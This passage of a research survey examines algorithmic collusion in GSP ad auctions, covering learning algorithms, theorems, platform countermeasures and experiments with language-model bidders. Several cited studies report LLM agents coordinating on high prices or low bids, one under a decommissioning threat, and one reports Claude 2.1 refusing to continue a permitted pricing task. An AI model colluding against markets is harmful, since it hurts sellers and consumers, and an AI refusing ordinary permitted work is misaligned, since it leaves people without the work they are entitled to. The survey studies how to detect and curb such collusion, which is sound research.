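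This is a demanding standard, as they acknowledge, because no agent of this kind can calculate the best plan. The gain also fell to 10.4 percent in five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable. The calculation assumes that the rival never changes its strategy, but a rival that kept learning might respond before the deviator had collected its gain. The study does show that a price war followed by a recovery can occur even when some deviations are profitable.

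When the researchers matched agents from different training runs, average prices fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each agent had learned to coordinate with its training partner, and this did not carry over to other agents. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they rematched agents that were still learning, though those agents partly recovered after tens of thousands of further rounds.

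In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) also find that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's goals. Calvano and colleagues had already conceded that their agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but noted that prices began to rise much earlier. The GSP agents likewise began to coordinate long before their 15-million-round runs ended.

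Given this dispute, the return to normal bidding within two to five rounds is weak evidence about whether the GSP agents collude. Bidder 3's response is more informative, but it needs the same controls. Researchers could force bidder 2's bid down as well as up, compare the results with those from untrained agents, and have bidders from different runs compete. They could also calculate each bidder's best plan against the others' final strategies, since three bidders with 15 possible bids each create only 3,375 combinations.

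### Learners that cannot collude on price

Another approach is to prove that some learning algorithms cannot end up colluding, which would make tests of their behavior unnecessary. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah do this for price competition between two sellers. They start from a modest requirement, that an agent should stop taking an action if another action has almost always done better. After t rounds, an action a is empirically dominated by another action a′ if

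> number of rounds in which a would have earned at least as much as a′ ≤ κ · t

where κ is a small fraction. A domination-avoiding learner is one that, in the long run, almost never takes such an action.

Many standard algorithms meet this requirement, including all mean-based learners, such as multiplicative weights, Exp3 and follow the perturbed leader. Multiplicative weights with a shrinking step size also qualifies, as does an agent that always plays the best response to how often its rivals have chosen each action. An agent with memory can still be domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each situation it remembers.

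Low regret alone does not rule out collusion. Nisan and Zerah construct two agents that switch together, at random, between a high price and a far higher one. No single fixed price would have earned either agent more over the whole run, so both have low regret even though they collude. Collusion is ruled out if an agent also has low internal regret, which means that for each action it took, no other action would have done noticeably better in the rounds where it took that action.

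The proof works by repeated elimination. In the pricing game, a price far above the competitive level earns less than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so both agents learn to drop it. Slightly lower prices were worthwhile only against a rival charging the dropped price, so the agents drop those next. The same process removes prices that are too low, until nearly all the prices they charge are within two grid steps of the competitive one. In simulations of the market that Calvano and colleagues used, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader both settled at the competitive price.

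The theorem doesn't apply to Q-learners because they look ahead. When a Q-learner estimates the value of a price cut, it includes the earnings it expects in later rounds. If price cuts have tended to lead to price wars, it may keep a high price even though a lower one would have earned more in almost every round. A domination-avoiding learner can't do this. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will not meet the requirement. Setting the discount factor to zero is therefore a natural test for collusion, because the agent can no longer give up earnings now for more later.

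### Why the theorem protects ad sellers less

Nisan and Zerah apply their theorem to price competition. Its implications for second-price and GSP auctions are inferences from their definitions, not results they state.

An action is dominated only if another action does strictly better. For a bidder that always loses a Vickrey auction, every bid up to its value earns zero, so none of these bids is empirically dominated, and a domination-avoiding learner may keep making any of them.

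Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights agents belong to the class that cannot collude on price, yet the seller in their Vickrey auction received about half the truthful price. The agents' low bids are consistent with the theorem because repeated elimination removes none of the weaker bidder's bids.

The theorem guarantees that domination-avoiding learners reach the competitive price in the equal-value control test, where both bidders value the item at 1 and cannot bid more than 0.95. Bidding 0.95 then earns strictly more than the lowest permitted bid, whatever the rival does. Once both agents drop the lowest bid, 0.95 earns strictly more than the next lowest, and so on until only 0.95 remains. The theorem does not guarantee the competitive price in the more realistic case of a bidder that always loses.

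In the GSP running example, elimination removes no bids. If both rivals bid 3, every bid below 3 earns nothing, so none of these bids is strictly better than another. A bid of 3 also survives because, if both rivals bid 0.2, it earns as much as any other bid of 0.4 or more, and more than a bid of 0.2.

Some low revenues still could not last with domination-avoiding agents. If the agents settled on fixed bids, those bids would have to be a one-shot equilibrium, because otherwise some bidder could do better every round by switching to another bid. For example, revenue could not remain at 2.4, because bidder 3 would learn to outbid the others. But it could remain at 7.2, or even at 5.4, which is little more than half the competitive benchmark.

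The same gap would weaken audits that look for collusion in market data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes such an audit for sellers' pricing algorithms. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) examines how often the audit would fail a competitive algorithm or pass one that enables high prices. The audit measures a seller's calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one. If the audit instead compared the seller's earnings with what a single fixed price would have earned, some algorithms with high prices would pass.

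If a regulator applied this measure to bids in a GSP auction, the agents behind the 7.20 outcome would pass, because none of them could have earned more by changing only its own bid.

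## Changes in rules and participants that raise or lower bids

If no bidder could gain by changing its own bid, auditing the bidders will not recover the seller's lost revenue. The seller can instead try to change the bids by altering the rules or the mix of participants. For example, it can hide rivals' bids or add a small share of random sales. It can also raise prices directly through hidden surcharges. Other changes affect the number of bidders, which rivals they face and what their software tries to achieve. Advertisers can also change the mix, for example by handing their bids to the same agency.

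### A bidder that bids at random

In each of their six auctions, Decarolis and colleagues added a bidder that picks one of the permitted bids at random every round. Real auctions can include such bidders, for example when a new advertiser tries out different bids.

With a random bidder in the auction, the learners' final bids were in the same order as their values in every run. Without the random bidder, this was true in only 80 percent of the Q-learners' runs with values 100, 90, 60 and 30, and in only 40 percent with values 16, 15 and 14. Adding the random bidder also raised revenue in all six auctions. With Q-learners in the four-bidder auction, revenue rose from 403.6 to 504.5.

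However, any extra competitor tends to raise revenue, and the researchers did not run a comparison with one more learner. The effect of competition alone can be roughly estimated by treating each random bid as the true value of an extra advertiser and assuming that everyone bids truthfully under VCG. The table compares the average revenue from this estimate with the revenue from the learners. The second figure in each cell includes the extra bidder.

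| Values per click | Competitive benchmark | Q-learners | Neural learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 / 3.07 | 1.30 / 3.04 | 2.07 / 3.31 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 / 12.7 | 9.15 / 13.74 | 10.46 / 14.45 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 96 / 110.8 | 98.06 / 124.69 | 90.82 / 112.03 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 390 / 472 | 403.6 / 504.5 | 344.3 / 488.6 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 990 / 1,114 | 884.7 / 1,088.7 | 827.2 / 1,025.4 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 43 / 74.2 | 52.36 / 79.14 | 37.59 / 74.58 |

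In the first five auctions, the increase in the benchmark is 56 to 81 percent of the increase in the Q-learners' revenue. The benchmark rises by more in the last auction, which had three bidders for three slots, because with an extra competitor the cheapest click is no longer free. So any extra competitor of the same strength would probably bring more than half of the increase in revenue.

Randomness may account for some of the rest, because it makes a learner's earnings depend more on its exact bid. In the running example, bidder 2 normally earns the same with any bid between its neighbors' bids. With a random bidder in the auction, it keeps the lower slot only if it also outbids that bidder. When the random bid is 1.8, bidder 2 earns 0.40 by bidding 1.9 and nothing by bidding 1.6. As long as bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 is effectively in a Vickrey auction for the lower slot, where a truthful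 bid of 2 is best. Its average bid rose from 1.66 to 1.93.

A platform could not collect all of this extra revenue by running the random bidder itself. At the learners' average bids in the four-bidder auction, the random bidder wins the top slot in 3 rounds out of 17 and pays an average of about 90 a round. The four learners therefore pay only about 414 of the 504.5, slightly more than the 403.6 they paid without the random bidder, and they get fewer clicks. The perfect efficiency score also does not count the random bidder, whose ad may be worth nothing to anyone when it takes the top slot.

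### Two advertisers with one agency

Many advertisers leave their bidding to an agency. If an agency has two clients in the same auction, it can choose their bids knowing that one client's bid may set the other's price. Suppose one agency serves bidders 1 and 2 in the running example. At the competitive benchmark, bidder 1 pays 1.6 per click because bidder 2 bids 1.6. If the agency lowers bidder 2's bid to just above 1, bidder 2 keeps its slot at the same price, and bidder 1 saves almost 0.60 on each of its 5 clicks.

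An agency can also gain when its clients are not next to each other, as Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, show. Suppose that it serves bidders 1 and 3. Bidder 3 has no slot, so the agency can lower its bid from 1 to 0 at no cost. Bidder 2 now gets the lower slot for free, and the bid at which it is indifferent between the two slots falls from 1.6 to

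> 2 − ⅖ × (2 − 0) = 1.2

Bidder 1 then pays 1.2 per click, and the seller's revenue drops from 10 to 6. Bidder 1 gains 2 of the lost 4, and bidder 2 gains the other 2 although it is not a client.

This outcome is the theoretical benchmark for a shared agency. It assumes that the agency maximizes its clients' joint profit, that independent advertisers follow the indifference rule, and that no client would do better by leaving. The agency may also only place bids that an outside observer could not tell apart from competitive ones. GSP and VCG earn the same revenue under that limit, but if it is removed, GSP earns less than VCG and may put ads in the wrong order, even though economists usually regard VCG as highly vulnerable to collusion.

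Competition between agencies does not reliably solve the problem. An agency's own bids affect what its clients pay, much as in a first-price auction. With several agencies, there may be no equilibrium in fixed bids, and bidding cycles like those at GoTo could return.

Decarolis and colleagues tested whether learning agents would find such strategies by having a single learner choose the bids of bidders 1 and 3 to maximize their combined reward. Each cell lists revenue with independent bidders first, then revenue with the shared agency.

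| Values per click | Theoretical benchmark | Q-learners | Neural learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 / 6 | 9.15 / 10.00 | 10.46 / 7.88 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 96 / 86 | 98.06 / 94.89 | 90.82 / 83.76 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 390 / 330 | 403.6 / 362.0 | 344.3 / 329.4 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 990 / 970 | 884.7 / 887.1 | 827.2 / 803.4 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 43 / 15 | 52.36 / 52.26 | 37.59 / 34.01 |

With neural learners, the shared agency lowered revenue in all five auctions, by 3 to 25 percent. The largest fall, in the running example, is very uncertain because the 95 percent interval around 7.88 runs from 1.21 to 14.55. The network optimizes only for the current auction, where bidder 3's losing bid changes neither client's payoff, so it could not have lowered that bid to reduce bidder 2's bid later.

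With Q-learners, revenue fell by 10 percent in the four-bidder auction. The agency cut bidder 3's bid from 48.3 to 35.9. Bidder 2's bid rose slightly, from 66.7 to 67.9, although the theory predicts a drop from 67.5 to 60. In theory, the agency's low bid is profitable because it leads other bidders to lower theirs. Because bidder 3's bid sets bidder 2's price, most of the saving went to bidder 2, which is outside the agency.

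In the running example, the shared agency raised revenue from 9.15 to 10.00. Bidder 3's average bid fell from 0.90 to 0.70, but bidder 2's rose from 1.66 to 1.76, and the share of efficient runs fell from 98 to 84 percent. This is probably because the agency had not finished learning. If its table covers every pair of bids on the 29-bid grid, it has 841 choices in each of 24,389 states, or about 20.5 million cells, and the runs lasted only 1.5 million rounds. Decarolis and colleagues also attribute the agency's small effect among Q-learners to the size of the table.

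### Evidence from Google's auctions

Agencies have had a measurable effect in the real market. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017 and records of which agencies served 6,000 large US advertisers. Agencies handled about 75 percent of the slots sold. Most belonged to seven networks, and the four largest accounted for about 70 percent of search volume.

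The researchers grouped keywords into markets and measured each market's concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all buyers' squared percentage shares. In markets affected by a merger, the index rose by an average of 245 points, about as much as when two networks that each hold 11 percent of a market merge. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimate that an increase of this size lowered Google's revenue by 11.3 percent.

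A keyword's growing popularity might change both its revenue and the number of agencies bidding on it, so simply comparing more and less concentrated markets could mislead. The researchers therefore used changes in concentration from 21 acquisitions and 2 divestments of agencies, since a network is very unlikely to buy an agency because of what happened in one small keyword market.

Revenue fell because the price per click fell, while the number of keywords and searches did not decline. This fits the theory of coordinated bids, but agencies can also lower prices by dividing keywords among their clients so that the clients rarely compete. The estimate includes both effects, and it doesn't show that learning algorithms discovered either strategy. Such coordination is generally legal because the agency makes its own decisions and the advertisers have no agreement among themselves.

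The 11.3 percent figure is a short-run effect. Google later changed its reserve prices and reduced the number of ad slots, which Decarolis and Rovigatti interpret as possible responses to the agencies' greater strength. Platforms can also offer bidding tools directly to advertisers. In an American Economic Association article, Decarolis warns that this could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

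### More bidders, reserve prices and budgets

A seller facing independent learners can also try to attract more bidders or set a reserve price. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (March 2026 version) compares these measures with changes in the bidding software. Its six sets of simulations cover first-price and second-price auctions of a single item. Each set gives most factors two levels and varies many at once, so that the effect of each can be estimated separately. The largest set varies ten factors over 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions each.

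The simulations include two kinds of contextual bandit. One uses Thompson sampling, and the other, LinUCB, adds a bonus to its estimate for a bid when that estimate is uncertain. The simulations also include budget-pacing bidders, which many real ad platforms use. A pacing bidder has a fixed budget for a period and multiplies its value by a factor to get its bid. It lowers the factor when it spends faster than planned and raises it when it spends too slowly. One version adjusts the factor in proportion to its current size, and the other uses a feedback controller that tracks accumulated over- and underspending.

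| Bidders | Four bidders instead of two | With a reserve price | First-price instead of second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, all values 1 | +21% | +6% | +1% |
| Q-learning, changing values | +24% | not varied | −11% |
| LinUCB | +57% | less than 6% either way | −19% |
| Thompson sampling | +21% | −19% | −9% |
| Pacing, proportional adjustment | +54% | negligible | +9% |
| Pacing, feedback controller | +37% | negligible | +29% |

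Doubling the number of bidders raised revenue substantially in every set and had the largest effect of any factor among the learning algorithms. For pacing bidders, the budget mattered most. Raising it from a quarter of the expected value of all the items to the full amount increased revenue by 94 percent with one version and 72 percent with the other.

The reserve price had mixed effects. In the first set, every bidder valued the item at 1, so a reserve of 0.5 ruled out low bids but was never above anyone's value. In the Thompson sampling set, values varied between 0 and 1, so a reserve of 0.3 must sometimes have been higher than every bidder's value, which probably explains part of the 19 percent loss.

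Exploration had a smaller effect. More exploration lowered revenue by 7 percent with LinUCB and 8 percent with Thompson sampling. For Q-learners, choosing random bids in proportion to their estimated value instead of uniformly changed revenue by less than 5 percent. Raising the Q-learners' discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by 11 percent, so the paper's conclusion that an algorithm's settings hardly matter compared with market conditions is stronger than its results support.

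Given these results, a GSP test must also consider budget pacing as a possible cause of low bids. A pacing bidder with a tight budget bids far below its value without colluding or failing to learn. According to the paper, this looks like collusion in outcome data but calls for different remedies. A simple check would be to increase the budgets and see whether bids rise.

The measures' effectiveness in a GSP auction would depend on which bids they affect. Suppose a fourth bidder with a value of 1 joins the running example. The competitive benchmark stays at 10, because the best losing bidder still values a click at 1. But if losing bidders choose at random among the five bids from 0.2 to 1, bidder 2 pays the highest losing bid. That price averages 0.60 with one losing bidder, 0.76 with two and 0.92 with five. Adding even weak competitors therefore recovers much of the revenue lost when a losing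 bidder is indifferent among its bids.

A reserve price could do the same more directly. In the running example, a reserve of 1 raises the lowest revenue in an efficient one-shot equilibrium from 5.4 to 7. In the outcome with revenue of 7.20, where agents see all bids, the reserve would replace bidder 3's average bid of 0.6 as the price of the lower slot. Revenue would then be 8.0 if bidder 2 still bid 1.2. Decarolis and colleagues did not test this, and a seller who doesn't know the bidders' values could easily set the reserve too high. The lower slot would go unsold with any reserve above 2, and both slots would go unsold with a reserve above 3.

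### Changing who meets whom

The remaining measures come from research on algorithms that set prices for goods. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* tests whether a platform can lower prices by changing which agents compete with each other. Four Q-learning agents play the two-firm pricing game of Calvano and colleagues in pairs. In half of the runs, the agents keep the same partner throughout, while in the other half the platform randomly re-pairs them after every episode, which averages about 50 rounds.

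Keeping the same partner raised profits in all 20 pairs of runs, by an average of 27 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits (95 percent interval, 20 to 35 percent). In 25 further comparisons using a simpler Q-learner, having one permanent partner raised profits by 23 percent of the gap compared with random pairing, while having about three permanent partners raised them by 5 percent of the gap, which could be due to chance.

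The effect did not depend on agents punishing price cuts. Prices rose as much in runs where agents could not see their rivals' prices and so could not respond to a cut. In those runs prices stayed high until the end of training, whereas the effect faded when agents could see each other's prices. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* suggests that partners' estimates drift upward together. When one agent tries a high price, the other earns more from whatever price it is charging, so both come to overrate high prices. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

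A search engine already decides which advertisers compete by matching keywords to searches. Broader matching would make each advertiser face more rivals, which might disrupt low bids that depend on two agents learning in step. It would probably have less effect on the 7.20 outcome. Bidder 2 could still learn to bid low if it met a different losing rival each time, as long as they all responded to its higher bids by bidding more themselves. Random matching would also make some ads less relevant to the search, a drawback it doesn't have in the pricing game.

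### Penalizing retaliation

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* changes the learning algorithm itself. Its method, called CURB, reduces an agent's reward if the agent treats a rival differently after the rival has departed from the cooperative path:

> adjusted reward = reward − λ × (distance between the agent's behavior after a departure and after cooperation)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability. If an agent charges a high price 90 percent of the time after cooperation but 20 percent of the time after a price cut, and a low price otherwise, the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. An agent that ignores what its rival did has a distance of zero and is not penalized.

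*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proves that when λ is large enough, threats of punishment cannot sustain any point at which two learners settle. A second component steers the agents towards the competitive equilibrium but does not guarantee that they reach it. In simulations, the method substantially reduced collusion between Q-learners that set prices or chose how much to produce. It also worked with deep Q-learning in the pricing game.

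The guarantee would cover less in a GSP auction, because no threat sustains the 7.20 outcome and the agents could stay there without being penalized. The penalty might still keep them from getting there, which would be worth testing. If bidder 3 no longer bid higher when bidder 2 did, bidder 2 would have no reason to lower its bid to 1.2, and revenue might stay near the 8.6 that agents without memory or foresight produce.

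Competitive GSP bidders also adjust to their rivals' bids, so the penalty could discourage ordinary competition while the agents are still learning. The seller would have to choose which of the many equilibria to steer towards. The method also requires agents to see their rivals' bids, which Google hides. An advertiser has no reason to install software that makes its clicks more expensive, so a platform or regulator would have to require it.

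### Adding human participants

Markets may also become more competitive when some participants don't use sophisticated software. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study this mathematically in a game where N sellers repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 1 and the lowest price wins the sale. Production costs nothing, so the competitive price is close to 0. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may keep the price at 1. They model a human as a seller who switches to a no-regret strategy.

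By choosing a milder threat, the AI agents can prevent a single undercutting seller from bringing the price down to 0. Suppose ten sellers all charge 1 until somebody undercuts them, and then charge 0.1 forever. At a price of 1, they share the market and each earns an average of 0.1 a round. A seller that undercuts the others can earn at most about 0.1 a round afterwards, so it has almost nothing to gain. If a no-regret seller undercuts anyway, the price falls to 0.1 and stays there.

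Collina and colleagues prove that if a seller with no more than the median profit switches, the average price is at most

> (1 + ln N) / N

This is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. If M sellers switch, whatever their profits were, the price is at most M / e^(M−1), or about 0.09 for five. The price is limited because a no-regret seller secures a certain share of the market's total profit however many competitors it has, which leaves less for the others to share at high prices. But if the AI agents know who has switched and adapt their strategies, they can keep the price high however many sellers there are.

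The pricing game is equivalent to a first-price auction of a single item, so the result carries over to that format more readily than to GSP. In the running example, a no-regret bidder would still break up the scheme that keeps revenue at 2.4, because bidder 3 could profit by outbidding the others. But it would not necessarily raise revenue above 7.20, because every bidder already has zero regret at that level and a losing no-regret bidder has no reason to prefer a bid of 1 to 0.2. A person who understood the auction might be more useful to the seller than a no-regret algorithm. If that person bid for bidder 3 and always bid the true value of 1, the price of the lower slot would rise from an average of 0.6 to 1, and bidder 2 would no longer gain anything by keeping its bid at 1.2.

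## Using language models as the bidders

Large language models are trained on text that includes a lot of writing about auctions, so unlike Q-learners they might bid truthfully without any feedback. They might also anticipate how rivals will respond and arrive at low bids within a few hundred rounds instead of millions. Researchers have studied both possibilities, though mostly in single-item auctions and with models that are now more than a year old.

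### How such a test works

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-table with a written prompt. A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt has to supply everything again in each round. In their auction experiments it contained:

- the goal, which was to "maximize the user's profit in the long run", with some advice on how to go about it
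- the agent's value for the item
- the results of the last 100 rounds, including the agent's own bids and profits, and the bid that won or would have been enough to win
- two notes that the agent wrote in the previous round, one with its plans and one with its insights
- a template for the answer, with space for observations, new notes and a bid.

The prompt gave no information about who the rival was. Each run lasted 300 rounds, so with three bidders, as in the running example, a run would take 900 calls to the model.

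Before letting agents compete, the researchers checked whether a single agent could find the best price for a monopoly. GPT-4 (version 0613) did so in all 12 runs when it kept its two notes between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both after every round. In a smaller comparison, none of the four other models found the monopoly price, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue within a few rounds in two of its three runs. A GSP test could begin the same way, by giving a model rivals whose bids never change and seeing whether it finds its most profitable slot. If it can't, its bids against other learners are weak evidence of whether it learns truthful or collusive strategies.

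### Do the models bid their value?

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the Vickrey control with five models. Three copies of the same model bid once for a single item, with values drawn at random between 0 and 49. The average error in the table is the gap between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value. The figures for people are reconstructed from published laboratory experiments.

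| Bidder | Average error | Bids within 2% of value | Remaining bids, below / above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.7% | 31% | 81% / 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 9.7% | 27% | 33% / 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 3.0% | 74% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 0.2% | 99% | one bid, below |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 4% | 94% / 6% |
| People | 5.6% | 27% | 8% / 92% |

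GPT-5-mini was the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering. In a first-price auction, it bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount, two-thirds of its value, so it wasn't just following a rule to bid its value.

Kolumbus and Nisan's weaker agent bid too low because it learned nothing from losing, whereas GPT-5-mini bid truthfully without any feedback. If bidder 3, which always loses, did the same, much of the revenue shortfall in the VCG control would disappear. But Shah and colleagues stressed in the prompt that there was only one opportunity to bid. They did not test GPT-5-mini with a long-run goal and the same rivals every round, where it might have a reason to bid less.

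GPT-4o did not improve when it bid repeatedly, with new values each time. Over 15 rounds of second-price auctions, its average error was 12.8 percent in the first five and 14.5 percent in the last five, a difference that could be due to chance. More rounds corrected some of the Q-learners' errors, but they may not correct GPT-4o's, which seem to come from how it approaches the problem.

Changing the description of the auction had a larger effect. In separate runs, Shah and colleagues kept the rules the same but described the bid as the point at which the bidder would automatically drop out as a price clock rose. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent, and the share of its bids within 2 percent of its value rose from 28 to 45 percent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the error rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent and the share fell from 62 to 37 percent. An experimenter therefore can't assume that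 a clearer explanation brings every model closer to truthful bidding.

How the prompt describes a bidder's value also matters. In *InfoBid*, Yin (2025) simulated second-price ad auctions with ten GPT-4o bidders and told some of them only whether their value was in the high or low tier. Those bidders adjusted their bids to their supposed advantage over the others. The distortion shrank when they also learned the average value in their tier.

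### One sentence in the prompt

Fish and colleagues ran their repeated auctions in March 2024, with two GPT-4 agents that valued a single item equally and paid their own bids when they won. They compared two versions of the advice in the prompt, both of which were true and didn't mention the rival. One was that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the agent wins. The other was that higher bids are more likely to win.

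Over 12 runs with each version, agents given the first sentence each earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per round, and agents given the second earned 0.6 percent. The seller receives whatever the two bidders don't keep, so revenue was about 77 percent of the value with the first sentence and 99 percent with the second, whereas competitive bidders would pay the full value or a cent less.

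The Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* paid only 24 percent of the value in the same kind of auction, but mostly around 90 percent once they were given the lowest winning bid and updated all their estimates. The language-model agents were also given the lowest winning bid. They paid clearly less or clearly more than the informed Q-learners, depending on which of two sentences they were given. Fish and colleagues report no auctions without either sentence, so it is unclear what the agents would have bid with neither.

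In a GSP auction, the first sentence would be bad advice because a bidder can lower its own price only by giving up its slot. A test of GSP bidders should therefore use several neutral wordings and report the results for each. Otherwise, a researcher could unintentionally produce "competitive" or "collusive" agents.

### Messages, pressure and shared history

Some striking reports of collusion come from experiments in which agents could talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers trade over 30 rounds in a double auction, where both sides name prices. Each seller valued a lot of metal at $80 and each buyer valued it at $100, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The agents in the table all used GPT-4.1.

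| What sellers could do or were told | Average trade price | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 |
| One message to the other sellers per round | $90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 |
| Messages, with pressure from the "CEO" | $96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 |

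Messages raised sellers' asking prices and made them more alike. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The effect on actual trades is less certain because the first two intervals overlap. Sellers who could send messages earned less in total because they held out for prices that buyers refused.

The clearest increase came from the CEO's message, which threatened to decommission agents with poor margins and told them that management was scoring the average price of their trades. An agent could respond to the scoring by holding out for a high price without any understanding with the other sellers. The $90 benchmark is also weak because, with five lots on each side, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. A price of $96 therefore does not by itself prove collusion, just as revenue below 10 doesn't in the GSP example.

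The effect of model choice was less clear. In a separate comparison, trades averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and the intervals again overlapped.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* has no such message channel. It tests whether users would choose collusive agents if they could pick a trained strategy and a way of adapting it during a short game. In pricing games where both firms had the same costs, at least one equilibrium of this choice led to collusive prices, whether the agents used Q-learning, another learning algorithm or language models. Language-model agents that had colluded more before the game tended to keep colluding, or to return to collusion after a rival had exploited them.

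The bid history in the prompt works much like the starting values in a Q-table, so a GSP test should start some runs with an empty history, some with a record of truthful bids, and some with a record of low bids.

Prohibiting collusion in the prompt may not help. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a written ban in markets where pairs of language-model firms choose how much to produce. Across 90 runs, the ban brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program used public market results to enforce rules with penalties, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 percent.

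### The missing GSP test

Searches of research preprints found no experiment in which language models bid against each other under GSP rules. Recent auction studies still tend to use a single item. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), for example, three language models bid for one item in a single round.

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing language models as bidders in GSP auctions. It uses prices from past eBay auctions and from AuctionNet, a simulated ad market where 48 automated bidders compete for three slots in a GSP auction. The study gave six small open models, including three sizes of Qwen3, a value and a menu of five or seven bids with the chance of winning at each, and asked them to pick the bid with the highest expected profit. However, it scored each choice as if the winner paid its own bid, and no rivals responded,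 so the experiment tests arithmetic and judgment rather than GSP strategy.

Its most useful lesson for a GSP test is that a tight limit on reasoning could raise bids and make agents look more competitive than they are. When the researchers cut reasoning off after 768 tokens (word fragments), the models' wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. In the eBay version, these errors cost bidders 7 to 17 percent of the profit that a simple calculator would have earned. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models closed at least 91 percent of the gap between their results without reasoning and the calculator's.

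The Vickrey results don't apply directly to GSP either. In the running example, three models that wrongly treated GSP as a Vickrey auction would bid truthfully and give the seller 12. Models that looked for their best replies could settle in any one-shot equilibrium, with revenue as low as 5.4. Better reasoning could lower the seller's revenue in this auction, even though it brought bids closer to true values in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

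Using a reasoning model doesn't necessarily make repeated competition tougher. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from December 2025. The experiment uses the market of Calvano and colleagues, in which competing firms would charge 1.47 and a monopoly 1.92. GPT-5.2's prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. Fish and colleagues did not repeat their auction experiment, so their evidence on repeated bidding still comes from GPT-4.

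### Which diagnostic tests still work

The incentive check uses only the bids, so it works for any agent. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers should compare a bidder's average earnings with what the best fixed bid would have earned on average against the range of bids its rivals made.

To test for indifference among losing bids, researchers can instruct the agent to choose the highest or lowest of equally profitable bids, since they can't reprogram how it breaks ties. If revenue changes while the winners' bids stay the same, the losing bidder caused the change.

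Foresight is harder to remove from a language model, which has no discount factor to set to zero. Asking it to care less about the future may not work. Fish and colleagues tried this in 12 pricing runs with GPT-4, adding to the prompt that profit now is always preferable to profit later. Prices averaged 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The instruction was mild, since it did not tell the agents to ignore later profit altogether, but the result shows that instructions cannot be relied on to remove foresight.

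Changing the situation is safer. Researchers could present each auction as the only one, with no history or notes, or bring in new rivals every round. If bidder 2 still bid 1.2, it would be unlikely to be doing so because of how it expected its rivals to respond. However, erasing the notes halved GPT-4's success in the monopoly test, so an agent without memory should first pass the test against fixed rivals. Otherwise, a change in its bids could reflect poorer play.

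Forcing a bid is easier with language models because an agent's whole state is in its prompt, so researchers can replay any round as often as they like. They could make 100 copies of one round, have bidder 2 bid 1.2 in half and 1.6 in the other half, and compare what bidder 3 bids next. Forcing lower bids would serve as a control. Researchers could also swap agents' notes and histories between runs to see whether bids stay low against unfamiliar rivals.

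Researchers can no longer run the test that depends on calculating a rival's best plan, because a language model responds to 100 rounds of history and its own notes, which can vary in far too many ways to list.

### What the written reasoning can show

Unlike Q-learners, language-model agents write an explanation for each bid. Fish and colleagues tested whether such text affects behavior. They went back to early rounds of their pricing experiment and replaced the agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, taken from another run. GPT-4 then set prices 0.039 higher on average than it had originally. Plans to undercut the rival lowered prices by 0.038. The text therefore influences the agent's prices, but both changes are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

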